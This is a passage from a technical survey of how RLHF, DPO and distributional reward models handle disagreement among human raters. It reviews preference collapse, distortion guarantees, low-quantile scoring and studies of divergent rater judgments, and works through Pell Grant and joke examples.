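where r(y) is the score of answer y and π_ref is the reference model, the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. Suppose the reference model was equally likely to include or omit the grant. The odds of omission after training are then exp(ln 4/β), or 4 to the power 1/β.

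| Penalty weight β | Odds of omitting the grant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 |
| 0.1 | about 1,050,000 to 1 |

The reward model and the votes are the same in every row. At β = 1 the chatbot reproduces the 80–20 vote, and at β = 0.1 it almost never mentions the grant.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for cases where a chatbot virtually disregards minority preferences. They trace it to the reference model rather than to a small β. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds from the reward model by the odds from the reference model. If the reference model's odds of omitting the grant were already 99 to 1, the trained chatbot's would be 396 to 1, even with a perfectly accurate reward model. If the reference model never mentioned the grant, the trained chatbot would never mention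 it either, whatever the reward score. The effect can also favour a minority. If the reference model included the grant four times out of five, this would cancel the 80–20 vote, and the trained chatbot would include the grant half the time.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether reference models are this lopsided by generating pairs of answers with two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model often gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that length is part of the cause. A model builds an answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer.

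If length is the cause, the test probably overstates the loss of minority views. A chatbot can mention the Pell Grant in thousands of wordings, each with a tiny probability. The total probability of all those wordings affects students, but comparing two exact texts does not measure it.

### Matching the votes

Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy, preference matching, which replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety. The chatbot maximises the average of r(y) − log π(y), so the best policy becomes π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)). This gives an 80–20 split between the two answers about the grant, whatever the reference model's split was. They prove that no other term of this kind has the same result, apart from variations that don't change the best policy.

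The direct version produced unnatural text. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which measures how improbable its text is, rose from about 7 with standard RLHF to 2,344. The new objective had removed the penalty that kept the chatbot close to ordinary language, and most possible strings of tokens are meaningless. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new term only to answers to which the reference model gave a high enough probability, and kept the old penalty for the rest.

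They measured success by the divergence between the chatbot's preferences and the reward model's. At best, the modified method reduced this divergence by 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and by 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68). They tried three values of β, and the largest reduction at each ranged from 13% to 41%.

The 41% came from β = 0.1, where Xiao and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by β, multiplying them by ten. They reasoned that the rescaled scores might be closer to people's true preferences. But if the original scores matched an 80–20 vote, the rescaled target would be about a million to one, so a chatbot could match it well and still ignore the minority. The 29% came from β = 1, which left the scores unchanged. In that setting, Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and its answers became more than twice as long. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge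 that their rule for recognising natural text is somewhat arbitrary and that they did not test industrial-scale models.

Even with perfect matching, low-income students would hear about the grant only one time in five, as often as the high-income students who don't need it. With the illustrative utilities, the mean would be 1.04, compared with 0.8 for always omitting the grant and 2 for always including it. Matching makes more sense when a chatbot estimates public opinion. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90–10 or 20–80.

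### Soft labels without a reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot's probabilities to fit the comparisons. DPO calculates the score gap between two answers from those probabilities, as β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds of one answer over the other. With hard labels, training keeps pushing that gap wider.

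*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares two ways of using soft labels in DPO. An existing method, conservative DPO, stops when the preference implied by the score gap equals the soft label. For the Pell Grant, it would stop at a gap of ln 4. But the gap is β times the shift in log-odds. At β = 0.1, a chatbot that started out equally likely to mention or omit the grant would again omit it at odds of about a million to one, even though the implied preference matches the vote exactly.

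The paper's own method multiplies the score gap in the loss by 2p − 1, where p is the soft label for the preferred answer. The factor is 0.6 for an 80–20 split, 0.1 for 55–45 and zero for a tie, so contested pairs have less influence on training. But training still pushes the model towards the majority's answer, and it keeps pushing after the model's preference for that answer reaches the vote share.

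In the experiments, this method produced better answers by the paper's standard. On Plasma Plan, a set of everyday planning tasks such as seeing a film, its answers beat GPT-4's 72.4% of the time, compared with 66.2% for ordinary DPO with hard labels and 35.7% for conservative DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rates were only 4.7%, 4.0% and 3.8% respectively. Conservative DPO was the best on average at predicting which answer the rater would prefer, but this did not improve its own answers. According to the paper, a chatbot that always outputs its most likely text gains little from an accurate picture of the whole distribution.

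These results provide little evidence about disagreement between people, because a language model, PaLM 2-L, both supplied the soft labels and judged the answers. A label of 0.8 recorded how confident that model was, not how 100 students had voted. With only one judge, the test could not have shown whether a minority was worse off. The paper also takes a label of 0.5 to mean that the two answers are equally good. With human votes, it could equally mean that two groups hold strong, opposite views, and the method would then ignore the pairs people care about most.

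### How much benefit can be lost

With the illustrative utilities, omitting the grant gives students a mean utility of 0.8 when the best achievable mean is 2, a ratio of 2.5. Gölz and colleagues study how large this ratio can get. They define a training method's distortion as the largest value, across all possible populations, of the best achievable mean utility divided by the mean utility the method achieves.

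Gölz and colleagues put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each person chooses with some randomness, following a personal Bradley–Terry model. The score gap in that model is the difference between the person's utilities for the two options, multiplied by a number s that sets how reliably people pick what is better for them. (They call this number β, but it is not the penalty weight.) People with weak preferences vote less consistently, so the vote shares carry some information about how strong people's preferences are.

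Votes lose that information once a group is nearly unanimous. If we divide the utilities in the Pell Grant table by ten and set s = 10, low-income students vote for inclusion almost every time, while high-income students vote for omission only 73% of the time. Inclusion then gets 41.5% of the votes instead of 20%, but still loses. If the grant's benefit were 5 instead of 10, the share would be 41.4%, almost the same, because low-income students would still vote nearly unanimously.

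Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2, or 5 in this example. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a head-to-head vote. The distortion of standard RLHF is at least about s for large s, even with no restriction on how far the chatbot may move from the reference model. When the chatbot has to stay close to that model, the distortion can grow exponentially with s, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it has no upper limit that depends on s alone. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.

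Nash learning would still omit the Pell Grant because, with only two answers, no rival can beat the majority's choice. A ratio of 2.5 is well within the guarantee. The guarantee covers only the worst case for average utility, so even a method with the best possible guarantee may not help a particular minority. It also depends on strong assumptions, notably that everyone's utilities share one scale and everyone chooses with the same reliability.

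Much of the difficulty disappears if the chatbot can give different students different answers. A company that knew each student's income could include the grant for low-income students and omit it for the rest. The mean utility would be 2.8, higher than any single answer can provide. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns one policy that takes account of each user's groups. It extends the best possible distortion guarantee to every group separately, even when the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the chatbot is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning almost no utility is lost.

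Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 with Nash learning. The result is encouraging, though coffee is a low-stakes subject and the test had only four options. Developers also have to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, and many students may not want to tell a chatbot what their parents earn. If the available groups are unrelated to need, the worst-case guarantee is no better than before.

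### Should strong preferences count for more?

Letting intensity outweigh headcount can be dangerous, even though it looks obviously right in the Pell Grant case. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users badly want its answers on history to include a conspiracy theory about a religious minority, and the other 80% would slightly prefer to leave it out. With the same utilities of 10 and 1, including the conspiracy theory has the higher mean utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against catering to the people with the most extreme preferences.

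Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count replaces each person's utility for an answer with the fraction of all answers that the person likes less, counting ties as half. This gives some protection against fanatics, because their favourites count no more than anyone else's. But it also gives a low-income student's need for the grant no more weight than a high-income student's mild distaste for it.

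The effect of capping the utilities depends on how the cap works. If each person's scale runs from 0 for their worst answer to 1 for their best, the high-income students' slight preference for omission becomes a full point. Omission then has a mean of 0.8 and inclusion 0.2, the same as the share of students who prefer each. If everyone shares one scale and only the most intense preferences reach 1, both the grant and the conspiracy theory win.

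The two cases differ in ways the utilities don't measure. The grant helps students pay for college, and a company can verify this without asking anyone how strongly they feel. The conspiracy theory harms people who may not be among the raters. It therefore seems safer for developers to give extra weight to needs they can verify than to how strongly raters say they feel, although someone still has to decide which needs qualify. Predicting a range of scores for each answer, as Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, could flag both answers as disputed but would not determine which minority should get the answer it prefers. Maximising the reward of the worst-off group has a similar weakness, because that group could be the one that wants the conspiracy theory.

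## Predicting a range of scores: the helpful and harmless dataset

To account for hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They built two versions, both of which learn from the same anonymous comparisons as an ordinary reward model.

### A mean and a spread for each answer

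The first version outputs two numbers for every answer: a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the scores vary around the mean. Together they define a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. To predict a comparison between answers a and b, the model treats each answer's score as a random draw from its own curve. The difference between two independent draws also follows a normal distribution, with mean μa − μb and standard deviation √(σa² + σb²). When a rater prefers a, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a's draw is the higher one:

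−log Φ((μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

Suppose a's score has a mean of 2, b's has a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The model predicts that a will win 76% of the time. Its loss is 0.27 if the rater prefers a and 1.43 if the rater prefers b. Raising a's standard deviation to 3 lowers the prediction to 62%. The loss then rises by 0.20, to 0.47, if the rater prefers a, and falls by 0.45, to 0.98, if the rater prefers b.

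An ordinary reward model could make the same prediction by moving the two scores closer together, so detecting the spread takes comparisons among more than two answers. Suppose an answer wins half its comparisons against a good answer and half against a poor one, while the good answer always beats the poor one. With one score per answer, the first answer would need the same score as both others, which is impossible because their scores differ. With a wide enough spread, it can win about half the time against either. However, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons alone do not determine the scale of the means and spreads, because doubling all of them leaves every prediction unchanged.

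### Ten possible scores

A bell curve has only one peak, so it poorly describes an answer that half the raters love and half hate. The second version, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call categorical, can have several peaks. It uses ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 and gives each answer a probability for each score. To predict whether a beats b, the model multiplies the two probabilities for each of the 100 pairs of scores, then adds up the products for pairs where a scores higher, plus half the products for ties. The loss is again the negative logarithm of this sum.

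Both versions draw the two scores independently, although a real rater judges both answers with the same needs and tastes. In the Pell Grant example, 20% of students gained 10 each from inclusion, and the other 80% gained 1 each from omission. Independent draws, with ties split evenly, predict that inclusion will get 28% of the votes (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5), but its actual share is 20%. Training to match the votes would therefore push a model away from the correct ranges. The ranges also don't show that the students who gain from inclusion are the ones who lose from omission. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when their method recovers the true distribution of utilities.

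### Disagreement is different from ignorance

A reward model's score for an answer may be uncertain because the model was trained on too few comparisons. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for measuring this kind of uncertainty, which more data can reduce. Distributional preference learning instead estimates how scores vary between contexts, such as different raters or instructions. If a fifth of students need the grant, collecting more comparisons won't change that fraction. The predicted range for an answer therefore need not shrink to a single score, even with unlimited data.

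In practice, the range can reflect more than differences in values. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes between two options aren't enough to separate lasting disagreement from noise or indifference, so voters' mistakes can widen the range too. A network might also predict a wide range because it can't extract enough information from the text to separate good answers from bad ones.

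To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt a statistic from regression:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + mean of σ²)

Var(μ) measures how much the mean score varies from one answer to another. The mean of σ² is the average variance within a single answer's range of scores. An r² of 1 means that the text given to the model explains all the variation in scores, while an r² of 0.5 means that half the variation comes from something outside that text. Comparisons don't determine the scale of the scores, but this doesn't affect r², which stays the same if every score is doubled.

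They first tried the method on artificial data. Each option was a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 had a utility of a for everyone, and the rest had a utility of either 2a or 0, depending on a hidden coin toss. Each option's mean utility was therefore a, so the options near 1 were best on average. Ordinary training instead closely followed the Borda count, as their theorem predicts. That count ranks the options from 0.8 to 1 level with those from about 0.35 to 0.45, because they lose half their comparisons against almost everything else. Distributional preference learning correctly gave the options from 0.8 to 1 much wider ranges than the others. The true utilities in this test have an r² of about 0.34, even though the coin affects only a fifth of the options.

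### Two instructions in one dataset

For a more realistic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Each item has two possible final replies and a label for the better one. Raters chose the more helpful and honest reply in one part of the dataset and the less harmful reply in the other. A reward model trained on both parts together isn't given the instruction each rater followed, so the instruction is hidden context.

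The instruction was meant to be hidden from the reward models, but the two parts of the dataset at first contained different kinds of requests, and the models learned to predict the instruction from the request. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the original rater, it agreed with that rater 63% of the time. This is similar to the agreement between researchers and raters in the original project, but not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

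They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, as a reward model on each kind of comparison separately and on the pooled data.

| r² by training data | Mean-and-variance version | Categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Pooled comparisons | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Pooling lowered r² in both versions, so the method did detect that something was missing. But r² is hard to interpret without a comparison, since a value of 0.53 corresponds to mixed instructions in one version and a single instruction in the other. The categorical values may be lower partly because Siththaranjan and colleagues added a small bonus for spreading probability over many scores, which they found made training more stable. A company with only a pooled dataset would struggle to tell whether an r² of 0.5 indicated a problem.

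### Judging an answer by its low end

Developers can also use a predicted range to choose answers by something other than the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by its 0.01 quantile, the value its score has a predicted 1% chance of falling below. For a normal distribution, this is μ − 2.33σ. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 gets −2.7, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets −0.2 and is preferred. The researchers call this approach risk-averse because it gives up some average quality to avoid bad outcomes.

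They tested it on 187 pairs of replies to adversarial prompts, with one safe and one unsafe reply in each pair, and counted how often each reward model scored the unsafe reply higher. To check usefulness, they also measured how often each model's scores matched human raters' judgments about which of two replies to an ordinary request was more helpful.

| Training data | Method and score | Preferred the unsafe reply | Helpfulness accuracy |
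|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Pooled | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Pooled | Mean-and-variance, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Pooled | Mean-and-variance, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Pooled | Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Pooled | Categorical, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range helped only when the models ranked replies by the low quantile. When they ranked replies by the mean, they chose the unsafe reply more often than the standard model did. The categorical version made 60 unsafe choices using the mean and 25 using the low quantile, compared with 47 for the standard model. The mean-and-variance version made only nine fewer unsafe choices than the standard model when using the low quantile, and that difference could be chance.

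The cautious score seems to reduce helpfulness only slightly, but this test was unlikely to detect its main danger. The two instructions rarely conflict on ordinary requests. In harder cases, where a full answer and a refusal are both defensible, a low quantile might favour refusal too often. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested only how the reward models chose between existing replies, and did not train a chatbot on the quantile score.

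Above all, this experiment mixed judgments made under two instructions, not judgments from two groups of people with different tastes. The same rater could have chosen one reply as more helpful and the other as less harmful without a conflict of values. The developers also knew which instruction should take priority on adversarial prompts, so they could tell that using the low quantile led to the right choice.

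The model trained on harmlessness alone scored the safe reply higher in 96.3% of pairs, while the one trained on helpfulness alone did so in about half. The lowest scores for the unsafe replies were therefore probably much worse than the lowest scores for the safe ones. Two equal groups of raters with opposite tastes would not produce this asymmetry. If one reply is worth 5 to half the raters and −5 to the rest, and the other reply is worth the reverse, both have the same low quantile, so the rule ranks them equally.

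### A joke that a fifth of people love

Scoring answers by a low quantile favours those that nobody minds when the question is a matter of taste. Suppose a user asks for a joke, and the chatbot can offer an absurd one (A) or a mild pun (B).

| | Worth to 20% of people | Worth to the other 80% | Mean | 0.01 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: absurd joke | 10 | −1 | 1.2 | −1 |
| B: mild pun | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

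A has the higher mean, and B has the higher low quantile. B would also win a majority vote, by 80 to 20, so the people who love absurd jokes lose under both the low quantile and the majority vote.

Choosing by the low quantile can also override a majority. If 98% of people loved A and 2% found it slightly annoying, its mean would be 9.78, but its 0.01 quantile would still be −1, and the pun would still win. This is a strange way to protect minorities, because a group's influence depends on whether it passes an arbitrary size. Any group larger than 1% can block an answer, however mild its objection, while a group smaller than 1% has no influence, even if the answer does it serious harm.

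Another problem with the mean-and-variance version is that it can penalise enthusiasm. A's true standard deviation is 4.4, so a normal curve with the correct mean and spread has a 0.01 quantile of about −9, although nobody rates the joke below −1. The extra penalty comes from the high ratings of people who love the joke, which widen the curve. If they rated it 20 instead of 10, the mean would rise to 3.2 but the quantile would fall to about −16. The effect may be smaller in practice, because a reward model trained on comparisons gets only indirect information about strength of feeling, through which other answers A beats.

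A low quantile also doesn't guarantee that low-income students hear about the Pell Grant. With the earlier utilities, the lowest value is 0 whether the answer includes the grant or omits it, so the two options tie. If including it slightly annoyed high-income students, giving them a utility of −0.1 instead of 0, omitting it would score higher. Using a low quantile lets minorities block answers they dislike, but here the low-income students need an answer that others find tedious.

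Judging each response by a low quantile of its predicted scores also rules out compromise across requests. Suppose half of a chatbot's users love football jokes and dislike opera jokes, the other half have the opposite taste, and everyone finds a generic joke acceptable. Users score a joke they love 10, one they dislike −1 and a generic one 1. Choosing by a low quantile selects the generic joke every time, so everyone averages 1. A chatbot that told football and opera jokes equally often would give both groups an average of 4.5. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes a rule that allows this, which calculates each group's average reward over all requests and maximises the lowest of those averages. The rule requires a separate reward model for each group, whereas developers can use a low quantile without knowing who belongs to which group.

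### Later tests

Later work mostly repeats the argument for caution without testing it on divisive answers. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) deliberately penalises answers that some users find excellent and others poor. It predicts 19 points along the range of scores for each answer and rewards the chatbot with the average of −exp(−λr), where r is the score and λ determines how much low scores matter. Of the two jokes, A gets the higher reward when λ is below about 0.02, and B does when λ is above it. Unlike the low quantile of a normal curve, this reward never falls when somebody likes an answer more. But with λ = 1, the 20% could never enjoy joke A enough to make up for the mild annoyance of the 80%.

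Dorka trained one chatbot on this cautious reward and another on the mean. The first chatbot's answers had higher predicted scores from the 5th to the 25th percentile and about the same mean. However, these scores came from the same reward model used to train the chatbots, and no people with opposing tastes judged the results. Dorka leaves training on raters' raw, conflicting labels to future work.

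In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared predicted ranges of scores with human disagreement. Their model starts from random noise and refines it into a score. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of scores that can have any number of peaks. They tested it on HelpSteer2 answers that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The ratings for 43% of the answers differed by at least two points, and 24% of the answers had both low and high ratings. The average distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that used the same overall distribution for every answer. For ratings of correctness, the model did better than the baseline on this measure but slightly worse on two others.

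The model was less good at identifying which answers were divisive. It predicted separate clusters of scores for 63% of the answers with both low and high ratings and 56% of all answers whose ratings differed by two points or more, but also for 38% of answers whose ratings differed by at most one point. Almost half of the predicted splits were therefore on answers that the raters roughly agreed about. Some of these may be real splits that a small set of raters missed, but a developer who penalised every predicted split would penalise many answers without good evidence that people disagreed about them.

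Wang and colleagues also ranked answers by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. This improved accuracy by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points on tests of correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. These tests label one answer as best, so they can't show how the penalty affects an answer that one group loves and another dislikes.

In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) argue that training on averages can't distinguish a divisive answer from a broadly acceptable one. They define an objective that is cautious about variation between raters, but focus on one that is cautious about which rival answers a response might face. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) goes further and treats disagreement between raters as a sign that the reward is wrong. That would be a poor assumption for jokes, where the 20%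 and the 80% are both reporting their preferences correctly.

Avoiding divisive answers is easier to defend when a group has to share one answer. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), a language model wrote statements for groups of people to agree on. The model did not use a low quantile, but the participants did disagree. In rounds where they took opposite sides on the original statement, 65.6% of the model's statements were less divisive than the original. These participants wanted common ground, but most people who ask a chatbot for a joke don't need it.

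## Separating quality from disagreement in reward models

Penalising an answer for a wide range of predicted scores makes sense only if the range shows how much people disagree, rather than the reward model's own uncertainty. Checking this requires comparisons that several people have judged separately. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released these individual judgements for two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

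MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Four raters judged each pair, rating one answer slightly or significantly better or the two as tied. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues treat a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They call a pair disputed if raters favoured different answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. This definition covers 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

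### What the raters disagreed about

The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes for the disagreement. They then sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset into these categories, allowing more than one per pair.

| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
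| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One disputed pair was about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, with one answer running to 356 words and the other to 53. Most of the remaining disputes were about refusals, including pairs in which both answers were refusals but differed in tone.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than raters' mistakes. That is probably right, but the evidence is indirect. They inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters, so a careless vote between two answers of very different lengths would count as a disagreement about length. They also agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, scoring 0.58 to 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. And when raters disagree because a request can be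 read in several ways, the cause is an unclear request, not a difference in taste.

Most of these disputes are milder than the one over the Pell Grant. The dispute over technical level comes closest to it, because an answer that suits an expert may be useless to a beginner.

### Wide gaps on disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues next trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on either the majority's choice or every individual vote. They tested each on 500 new pairs.

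On MultiPref, the model trained on majority votes gave its favoured answer an average probability of 0.79 when no rater had rejected the majority's choice, and 0.66 when most raters had declared a tie. Training on every vote lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.58, but made the model no better at distinguishing a clear preference from a tie.

Another model learned to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores from merged ratings. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on undisputed pairs and 1.22 on disputed ones. Among disputed pairs, the gap was wider, at 1.34 points, when the disagreement was sharper and raters had significant preferences in both directions.

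In principle, a Bradley–Terry model trained on every vote can match the vote share of any single pair, but here it failed to do so on pairs it had not seen. It did not learn from the votes which kinds of answer divide people.

To measure this failure, Zhang and colleagues treated a small score gap as a prediction of disagreement and calculated how often a sharply disputed pair ranked above an agreed one in predicted disagreement. Guessing would give 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models got 0.44 to 0.49, and Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia, got 0.40. Figures below 0.5 mean that the gap tended to be wider on disputed pairs. This may be because answers that sharply divide people also look very different, such as a refusal and a full reply, and a reward model that strongly favors one kind will score them far apart.

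### Using the strength of each vote

Zhang and colleagues propose a distributional model that predicts a mean and a spread for each answer's score, like the earlier model by Siththaranjan and colleagues, but also learns from ties and from the strength of each preference. It treats the difference between two answers' scores as a draw from a normal distribution. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The same cut-points apply in the other direction.

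Suppose two answers have the same mean. The table gives the predicted votes when the standard deviation of the difference is 1 and when it is 3.

| Standard deviation | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 24.2% | 38.3% | 24.2% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 12.5% | 13.2% | 12.5% | 30.9% |

Forced choices would give a 50–50 split in both rows. Graded votes let the model distinguish people who barely care from people with strong, opposing preferences.

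The model also drops the assumption that a rater's scores for the two answers are independent. During training, the variance of the difference is

σa² + σb² − 2ρσaσb

where ρ is the share of raters who declared a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 that the researchers tuned. More ties imply that raters see the answers as alike, so the two scores move together and their difference varies less. This only allows for positive correlation, whereas in the Pell Grant case the correlation is negative.

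The new model ranked sharply disputed pairs above agreed ones 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2. The earlier version, which ignores ties and preference strength, did so 54.9% and 57.3% of the time. A third design, which predicts how raters' votes will be distributed over HelpSteer2's five scores, had the highest rate on that dataset, at 64.8%. The new model predicted individual preferences about as accurately as Bradley–Terry (66.4% on MultiPref), while the earlier version reached only 53.3%.

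These are modest successes. Only 11% of MultiPref pairs are sharply disputed, so a test set of 500 pairs probably contained about 55 such pairs, and the 61.5% figure could be off by several points. A developer who used the model to flag disputed answers would miss many and flag many that nobody disputes.

### Removing the disputed cases

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use such predictions to remove disputed examples or treat them separately. They tried this on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbots' answers to real users' requests. For 21 of the 50 requests their model rated most divisive, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the ones that complied. In six other cases, a chatbot asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred another chatbot's answer in five of them.

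Language-model judges seem to have the same fault as reward models. On MultiPref, a standard judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on.

Removing such requests from a benchmark seems reasonable, because a chatbot shouldn't lose points for a defensible policy, but removing them from training is harder to justify. Users will still make those requests, and the chatbot will answer them according to its starting behaviour and whatever it learned from undisputed cases. Neither the minority's votes nor the majority's would then have any effect.

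### Twenty-five ratings for each answer

With four raters per pair, it is hard to tell how divided people are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more votes per item on fewer items. For each of 50 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, they collected 25 ratings of each of 15 answers and 25 comparisons of each of 10 pairs of answers. They then compared the average human rating with scores from six reward models, four language-model judges and 56 language models, using each language model's perplexity as its score.

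All three kinds of score correlated less well with the average rating when raters disagreed, and when the answers were of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that current models assume everyone shares one idea of quality. Reward models may give quite different scores to two answers that people like equally on average, and a chatbot trained on those scores will learn to favour the higher-scoring one.

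Part of the drop would occur even with a perfect reward model. If 25 ratings are spread evenly over a five-point scale, their standard deviation is 1.41 and the standard error of their average is 0.28. If the true averages of such answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, a reward model that predicted them exactly would correlate only about 0.73 with the measured averages. The subsets were also small. The most disputed 2% of the 750 rated answers is 15 answers, and the largest subset, 16%, is 120.

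The comparison also used only the average rating, so it did not test whether any model can predict how raters split. An answer that everyone rates 3 has the same average as one that half rate 1 and half rate 5. The 25 ratings would allow a direct check of the spreads that distributional models predict. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the paper's better-known claim that chatbots all produce similar answers, but the three results they re-examine do not include this comparison with human ratings.

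### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even perfect data would leave a gap if raters only said which answer they preferred. In the mean-and-spread model, a vote share fixes a single number, the difference between the means divided by the combined spread:

(μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb²)

If scores for answers a and b are independent and normally distributed, and 69.1% of raters prefer a, then the difference between the mean scores is 0.5 times the combined spread (the square root of the sum of the two variances). The means could be 1 and 0 with a combined spread of 2, or 0.1 apart with a combined spread of 0.2. A combined spread of 2 could come equally from both answers (standard deviations of 1.41 each), almost entirely from a (1.94 for a and 0.5 for b), or almost entirely from b. The preference rate gives only one equation for four unknowns, the two means and the two standard deviations.

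Comparing a and b with other answers can help determine which has the wider spread, but Fang and colleagues prove that two ambiguities remain however many comparisons there are. Adding the same constant to every mean changes no prediction, because the constant cancels out in μa − μb. Multiplying every mean and every spread by the same positive number also changes no prediction, because that number cancels out of the fraction. The Bradley–Terry model has only the first ambiguity, because it fixes the amount of noise in advance.

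Neither ambiguity affects the choice among existing answers to one request. If μa − 2.33σa is greater than μb − 2.33σb, it stays greater after both answers' scores are shifted or rescaled together, so even the low-quantile rule picks the same answer.

The scale does matter when developers train a chatbot on the mean scores with a fixed penalty weight. An 80–20 vote implies a gap of 1.19 between the means if both spreads are 1, and 2.38 if both are 2. With a penalty weight of 1 and two answers that start out equally likely, the best policy favors the majority's answer by 3.3 to 1 with the smaller spreads and 10.8 to 1 with the larger ones. Both reward models predict the votes equally well, but the chance that the policy gives the minority's answer falls from 23% with the first to about 8% with the second.

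The proof applies one shift and one scale to the whole dataset. But raters only compare answers to the same request, so the proof also works with a different shift and scale for each request. A model could double the means and spreads for cooking questions but not for history questions, and still predict every vote correctly. Comparisons alone therefore can't show that cooking divides people more than history does. The r² statistic has the same weakness, because it changes if the scores for only some requests double.

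### A correlation that needs another explanation

Fang and colleagues found that the means and spreads an ordinary mean-and-spread model learned on HelpSteer2 were strongly correlated across answers. They present this as a sign that the model had failed to separate quality from disagreement.

The two proven ambiguities can't produce such a correlation. For example, changing every mean from μ to 2μ + 5 and every spread from σ to 2σ leaves their correlation unchanged. The network computes the mean and the spread from the same internal summary of the answer, and it may have seen too few comparisons to learn how they differ, which could explain the correlation. Different scales for different requests could also contribute.

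The correlation between quality and disagreement could also be real. If people mostly agree about excellent answers and disagree about mediocre ones, a correct model would show that correlation. A weaker correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is better. Testing that would require comparing the predicted spreads with how widely raters actually differed.

### Two thresholds

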